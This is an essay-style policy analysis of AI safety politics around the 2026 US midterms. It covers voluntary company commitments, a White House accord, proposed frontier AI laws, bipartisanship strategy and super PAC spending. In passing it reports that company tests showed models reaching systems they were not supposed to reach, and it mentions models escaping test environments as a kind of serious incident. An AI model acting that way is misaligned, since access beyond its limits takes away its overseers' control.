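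Whatever the cause, the change hurt Anthropic's credibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. A board member now used the same image to describe what Anthropic wanted to avoid. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

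The old policy did lead Anthropic to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it turned on in May 2025, so that conclusion goes too far. But the promise to pause was valuable only if it would hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic withdrew it even though, as the company wrote, a situation in which pausing would backfire "has not yet arisen". *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the danger of a vicious cycle in which looser promises speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its promises again.

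### An accord with Trump

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All but xAI had also signed the Biden commitments.

They agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

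- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- An internal team that checks those controls
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord and the Biden commitments both call for testing inside and outside the company. The accord goes further on the board's role, but none of its four layers concerns bias, privacy or watermarks, which the Biden commitments covered. Companies seem to be seeking favor in a mild way, by signing whichever version of a safety promise the current president wants. If so, the parts both presidents wanted should be the most durable.

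The companies clearly had other motives too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give the public and "our customers" confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The companies needed that confidence because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach, and 73% of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported the poll and also noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

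The companies and the president could both have wanted to forestall regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but they set no date. Wang and colleagues had criticized the Biden commitments because the public had no way to check whether companies complied. The new accord does not appear to fix this, since the auditors report to each company's own board.

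### Companies that asked for a slowdown

In 2026 some people in the industry asked for much more than promises. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

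Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
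- The government could hold back training that it considers too risky.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has evaluators working inside the company and observes a speed limit of 14 days. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei proposes for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much further Anthropic would go if a law also bound its competitors.

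Sacks replied to Amodei's September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes the reply and notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position. Any single company is free to slow down, as Sacks suggested, but companies that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust case, because competitors generally can't agree to limit what they produce. A company that slows down alone faces the disadvantage that led Anthropic to drop its pause.

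A company's conviction is hard to tell apart from its commercial interest, but its record under both parties helps. Amodei has asked for regulation since at least July 2023, when he testified to the Senate under Biden, and he repeated the request under Trump in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His position hasn't changed with the party in power, although his tone has sometimes been accommodating. After Sacks criticized Anthropic in October 2025, Amodei stressed how much the company agreed with the administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

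Altman's position has changed more. In 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In May 2025, he told a committee with a Republican majority that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 for a federal law modeled on recent and pending state laws, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". These changes are roughly what we would expect if the motives were to win political favor and forestall regulation, especially since the plan came out a day after Trump's executive order on AI oversight. But the technology also changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so Altman could have sincerely changed his mind both times.

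The employees' letter is the clearest sign of conviction, since most of its signers had little to gain personally. It also gives executives a practical reason to act. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies whose offers they declined which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, employees can keep up some of the pressure for safety when the government loses interest.

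### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Axios reported that he made the same charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan. The theory is that a company with plenty of lawyers and safety staff can afford to comply with strict rules that would cripple a startup.

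The charge is plausible when rules cover small companies. In October, Sacks objected to a bill he said Anthropic had written. He said it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he added that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. A higher threshold, or one based on revenue, would answer much of his objection.

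The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the speed limit well. A mandatory wait between models hurts the leading company most, and Karpf describes Anthropic as the company winning the race. Evaluators with an employee's access would also see much that a company would rather keep private. Anthropic might still gain if the rules made customers trust it more, but that would be a benefit of good regulation, not capture.

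Karpf instead argues that the head of the leading company shouldn't decide how fast the industry moves. That is a good reason for Congress to write its own bill rather than rely on voluntary promises, which would give Amodei and his competitors even more control.

Amodei's plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. How companies respond to the new Congress will show which of them meant what they said. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could veto a strict law, so the threat of one has risen only somewhat. Companies that mainly want to prevent such a law will probably make new promises in 2027 while lobbying against the toughest bills. A company acting on conviction will probably support a bill even if some of its provisions would cost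 the company money.

### Banks that left a climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a clearer example of voluntary promises collapsing around an election. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support, and members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. It grew from 43 members to nearly 150 at its peak.

Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024. Goldman Sachs left the UN-backed Net Zero Banking Alliance on December 6, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed that month. Morgan Stanley left on January 2, 2025, and JPMorgan Chase left the following week. The six largest American banks had all left before Trump took office. Only three small American banks remained, according to Global Trade Review's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The alliance shut down in October 2025, according to AFP's *UN-backed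 climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Before the election, Republican officials in several states and in the House had investigated member banks, according to ESG Dive, and Republican politicians had warned that belonging to the alliance could break antitrust law. After the November election, their party was about to control the federal government as well. Keeping the promise now risked a federal investigation, which made F in the formula negative.

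Rising costs offer another explanation for the departures. In 2022, when Democrats controlled Washington, several large American banks threatened to leave the alliance if it enforced its targets more strictly, and it assured members that it wouldn't add requirements. By 2024 members' detailed plans for cutting emissions were coming due, and a campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Banking Alliance Aimed At Limiting Fossil Fuel Investments Collapses* said that banks everywhere were getting cold feet. JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). But costs that had built up over years don't easily explain why six banks left within five weeks of each other, a month after an election. Most likely, the commitment was already becoming expensive and the election made it politically risky as well.

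Their departure may not have mattered much for the climate. A study published by the European Central Bank found that signing up had made a negligible difference to progress on climate goals, according to Climate Home.

No major AI company has publicly abandoned the 2023 commitments in this way. The simplest explanation is that Trump's administration stopped asking for those promises but didn't punish companies for keeping them. It came closest in its dispute with Anthropic over military use, and Anthropic kept its restrictions. But the banks' experience suggests a weakness in the White House accord, under which the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law, so a later administration or a state attorney general could call those meetings collusion.

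### When breaking a promise breaks the law

Laws such as California's SB 53 can make a company's own promise binding. A company decides most of what goes into the safety plan that SB 53 requires, but since January 2026 the law has also held the company to it:

- The company must follow the plan, and may not make materially false statements about whether it does.
- If the company breaks these rules, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.
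- If the company makes a significant change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

California's SB 53 therefore lets a company withdraw a safety promise as long as it does so openly. In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it announced and explained the change. A company can also choose which of its promises the law covers. Anthropic's best-known safety policy, for example, leaves SB 53's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks".

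Enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague plan is harder to violate than a specific one. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A legislature can prevent such vagueness only by setting a minimum standard for the plans, which the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would apply to the largest companies.

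California enforces SB 53, so the law would still help a promise survive a change of power in Washington. Federal law also forbids companies to deceive customers, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and a president's appointees can decline to act. Shareholders can sue without any official's permission. Anthropic sold stock to the public in November 2026, so if it misled investors about its safety practices, they could take it to court under any administration. They would have a harder time claiming that nobody had warned them about the technology, because Anthropic said in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

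## Whether AI safety advocates should protect bipartisanship

Most AI safety advocates want a law because companies are least likely to keep safety promises when no law binds their rivals. After the midterms, advocates can either work mainly with the Democrats, who will control Congress, or accept a weaker bill that keeps Republicans involved. They have debated this choice among themselves for years. Some feared that one party would come to define itself by opposing AI safety, as happened with gun control. Others replied that many major reforms began as one party's cause, and that politicians easily ignore ideas nobody is fighting over.

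### The argument in four steps

The case for protecting bipartisanship goes roughly like this:

1. Issues that divide the parties tend to stall in Congress.
2. AI safety rules have to stay in force under several governments.
3. Advocates' choices affect whether AI safety divides the parties.
4. Advocates should therefore give up some of a law's strength to keep both parties behind it.

In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), the political scientist Sarah Binder found that Congress deadlocks more often as the parties move apart, sometimes on three-quarters of the most prominent issues. She measured this by listing the issues that New York Times editorials discussed and checking how many Congress acted on. But bills that both parties support can stall too. In June 2026 a House committee approved an AI security bill by 29 votes to 0, according to Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*.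 By mid-September House leaders still hadn't brought any of the summer's AI bills to the floor, and Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called a federal consensus "almost unimaginable this year".

Bipartisan agreement may not be enough to pass a bill, but Democrats will need it in 2027 because they can't pass one without several Republican senators and President Trump's signature.

The second step assumes the danger will last through several governments. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark now thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Anyone who agrees with him might prefer a strict law that lasts four years to a mild one that lasts twenty. But a new president will take office in January 2029, so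 a law passed in 2027 would have to survive at least one change of government to last four years.

A rough way to compare two bills is to multiply three things:

B = p × s × Y

A bill's expected benefit is the chance that it passes, multiplied by the share of the danger it removes while in force and the number of dangerous years it covers. Suppose that in 2027 a strict Democratic bill would remove 60% of the danger but has only a 10% chance of becoming law, while a milder joint bill would remove 30% and has a 40% chance. The expected benefit for each year in force is 0.06 for the strict bill and 0.12 for the joint bill, so the joint bill is better even if it lasts no longer.

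Suppose that under a Democratic president in 2029 the chances rise to 50% and 70%. The scores become 0.30 and 0.21, so the joint bill would have to last more than 1.4 times as long to be better. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm from waiting two years. But they suggest that the case for compromise depends at least as much on who is president as on how long laws last.

Skeptics of the third step doubt that advocates have much influence. Trump's return did more than any campaign to change each party's confidence in the government, and electricity bills helped turn people against data centers. But a few people can have a lot of influence on a particular bill. In Idaho, one sponsor won over both parties by presenting his bill as being about transparency rather than racial bias.

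The forum post *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* warns that people are starting to see AI safety as left-wing. It proposes that safety organizations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, that their public figures keep their views on other causes private, and that the movement cultivate champions on both the left and the right. The warning is only an impression, but most of the advice would be easy to follow. The exception is a large one, because endorsements over AI are the most likely to tie safety to a party.

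Joe Biden's presidency came closest to testing the third step. Many advocates worked with his administration because they didn't expect Congress to act. Some now think his executive order was enough to turn Republicans against measures they had no strong view on before. Others think Republicans were mostly rejecting Biden and that their opposition to the measures was weak. Trump's June 2026 order, which sought early government access to new models, fits the second view better. Association with one party can evidently do damage, but it may not be permanent.

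The fourth step leaves open how much of a bill's strength to give up. A concession is worth making if it wins votes the bill needs or helps the law last. The research on whether bipartisan support makes laws last is discouraging, so winning votes is the better reason to concede. A sponsor who already has enough votes gains little by conceding more.

Representative Lori Trahan's plan to strengthen her FRONTIER Act will soon test how much she has to concede to keep Republican support. She wrote in December that the bill's requirements had once felt like the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress but were now "table stakes". Her new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model when its developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk. If her Republican co-sponsors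 accept these changes, she conceded more than she needed to in the July bill. If they leave, she will have to decide which of the new provisions are worth losing them for.

### What one party could do alone

A party that adopts AI safety as its own cause could work harder for it than two parties that agree only shallowly. According to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor in 2026. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who defeated Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election. A candidate whose party had no settled view of AI seems unlikely to have taken that position so close to an election.

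A party's commitment to a law also matters after the bill passes. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official who didn't care about safety could leave the system of licensed evaluators unused. A party that had campaigned on the law would have reason to hire capable staff, write the licensing rules quickly and defend the agency's budget. Most of the Affordable Care Act has survived, partly because Democrats kept defending it.

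A large majority can also pass a stricter bill, at least in the House. And voters may find it easier to reward or punish politicians whose positions clearly differ, which is one reason to want party leaders to take the strong stand that Sanders and Schneier called for in March.

However, the political energy so far is mostly about data centers. The New Republic's *Wedge Issues* describes how Democrats used the issue to win in 2025. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates. In Virginia, John McAuliff flipped a legislative seat by tying his opponent to the growth of data centers. In Georgia, Democrats took 60% of the vote against two Republican utility regulators. None of these campaigns was about testing frontier models, and a party could keep all its promises on electricity without passing an AI safety law.

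The 2026 exit poll has a similar problem because its question combined AI and data centers. 56% of voters rated them a major or crucial influence on how they voted for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that larger shares cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races. Democrats therefore have a mandate to restrain the industry, but it isn't clear that they will put much effort into safety in particular.

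The bipartisan strategy looks better for 2027, mainly because a bill backed by only one party is very unlikely to become law. The choice will be much closer if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, though Democrats would probably still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

### Agreement for different reasons

Republicans and Democrats can support the same law for different reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people can often agree on a particular question without agreeing on the principles behind it. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021, arguing that people worried about its present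 harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could work together on policy.

The likely positions of three hypothetical people show where an agreement might hold: a conservative worried about children, a progressive worried about corporate power, and a researcher worried about loss of control.

| Measure | Conservative | Progressive | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports of serious incidents | For: parents learn of dangers | For: companies can't hide failures | For: they give early warning |
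| Outside tests before release | For, if they cover harm to minors | For, if the company doesn't choose the tester | For, if they cover deception and escape |
| Age checks for chatbots | For | Torn, because companies would collect more personal data | Little interest |
| Federal power to stop a release | Wary, because officials might use it to control speech | For | For |
| Licenses for frontier developers | Wary of a new federal agency | Wary of shielding big companies from new rivals | For |

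All three could support the first two measures, which make the industry more open to outsiders. They disagree about who gets power and how that person may use it. This is nearly the reverse of the debate over social media, where the parties agreed on the target but wanted opposite remedies.

The agreement will come under strain when the details have to be settled, such as what counts as a serious incident. Conservatives may include a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, while researchers are thinking of a model that escapes its test environment. The FRONTIER Act's July definition is mostly closer to the researchers' view. Adding every harm to children would please conservatives but could start an argument over speech, so a separate bill on chatbots and minors might be wiser. However, once conservatives had those protections, they would have less reason to vote for the safety bill.

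In June 2026 the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley jointly demanded that data centers disclose their energy use. Penta Group, which advises companies, expects such alliances to break up easily when the subject moves from disclosure to enforcement. This seems right, and it fits the early state laws, where Republicans were more comfortable with openness than with formal regulation.

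Penta has weaker support for its other claim, that the parties agree on physical matters, such as where to build data centers, and split on abstract ones, such as jobs and trust in government. The partisan gaps it lists range only from 11 points on siting to 14 on fear of losing one's own job, and a 3-point difference is too small to support that distinction.

People with different motives can unite behind a measure only if they already want it. A year before the midterms, Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted Sanders and Schneier as saying that Republicans, following Trump, cast doubt on any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats resisted concentrated corporate power. That description fits Republican leaders better than the party's voters, most of whom support government testing of AI. Bipartisan agreement would therefore be easiest to build among voters and with the few Republican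 politicians who have already broken with their leaders.

### What the political committees did in 2026

In 2026 advocates and the industry also tried to influence who would sit in Congress, mostly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits.

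Much less went directly into races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused committees, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million from a different tracker. Some of the remaining money was unspent, and some was never meant for campaigns. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company ruled out using its donations on elections.

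The committees that favored safety rules outspent those that favored light regulation by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. This was partly a fight within the industry, since people at OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund opposite sides. The results below come from Gage and leave out safe seats.

| Committee | Main backers | Party strategy | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | One arm for each party | One Democrat won; three Republicans lost |
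| Public First (safety rules) | Anthropic and some of its staff | One arm for each party | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (safety rules) | AI company employees and teachers' unions | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together (safety rules) | Democratic strategists and donors | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

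Party predicted the results much better than AI policy did. Across the first two networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the network that wanted light regulation backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed his Republican opponent. These results can't show that voters punished candidates for opposing safety rules, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

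The perfect records of the other two committees are less impressive for the same reason. Together they claim to have defeated eleven opponents, but both targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten, nine of them Republicans. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a committee's choice of races can make its record look better. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

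Public First's attempt to help both parties left it with few new Republican allies. The attempt may still have been reasonable, since nobody could have known early in the year how badly Republicans would do. But the safety side's largest expenditure supported a Democrat anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that committees favoring safety rules spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. That was about 43% of their side's spending for the year. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him.

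Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and told both camps that he wouldn't follow either. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favors regulation, argued that the fight still helped because it showed politicians that they could survive the industry's anger. He said Leading the Future came out of the race "not a particularly imposing force". It did become more cautious, and by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But growing anger over data centers would have been a good reason for caution even without the Bores race.

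AI super PACs supported candidates from both parties, but their campaign messages weren't bipartisan. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these may deepen hostility between the parties, but at least they don't link either party to a side of the AI debate.

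That could change by 2028. Hashim and Irwin report that a spokesman for Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future, and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Hashim and Irwin expect the committee to return with a much more partisan plan. Tomorrow Together has begun a campaign to shape the Democrats' AI agenda, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). If each side comes to fund only one party, voters will start to hear clear party cues about AI, and a group such as Public First may struggle to find Republicans who want its help.

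### Writing a law that can survive a flip

If a party reversed its position on AI safety, it would be less willing to keep a law it once supported. Legislators can prepare for this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

Advocates can insist on sponsors from both parties from the start. Voters then see members of their own party supporting the law, and neither party can easily describe it as the other's project. But this gives the most reluctant sponsor something close to a veto over the text. Sponsors also retire or lose their seats, and they may not bring their colleagues along. Republican sponsors of climate bills in the 2000s didn't win over the rest of their party.

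Incident reporting can give both parties the same facts to argue about. A good model is the NASA program that has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize them for accidental violations that they report within ten days. Trahan wants near-miss reports from AI companies, and in October the administration's Super Intelligence Force ordered work on incident reporting, so the idea already has support from both sides.

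Accident reports don't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Keeping them confidential would encourage companies to be honest, but the public wouldn't learn what happened. Publishing them would fix that but give politicians something new to fight over along party lines after every accident.

An independent board, with members from both parties serving staggered terms, would make it harder for one president to replace everyone who judges AI models. This protection has weakened. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, and that May the Supreme Court let him keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A balanced board can also deadlock. The Federal Election Commission often does, because it needs four votes to act and no more than three of its six seats may go to one party. Deadlock would be a serious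 fault in a body that might have to stop a model within days.

Scheduled renewal, in which a law expires unless Congress extends it, makes skeptics more willing to try a new rule and forces lawmakers to revisit it as the technology changes. It also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension, but Congress never sent him one, and the ban expired in 2004. But Congress has repeatedly extended the federal backstop for terrorism insurance that it created in 2002, because insurers and property developers wanted it.

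AI companies are more likely to lobby for preemption of state laws than for their own safety duties, so it would make sense to let the preemption expire and leave the duties permanent. Companies would then have to return to Congress to renew the preemption, and safety advocates could ask for something in exchange. But restoring the three-year limit from the June draft of Trahan's bill could lose Republican votes, because companies deciding where to invest want to know which rules will apply in the fourth year.
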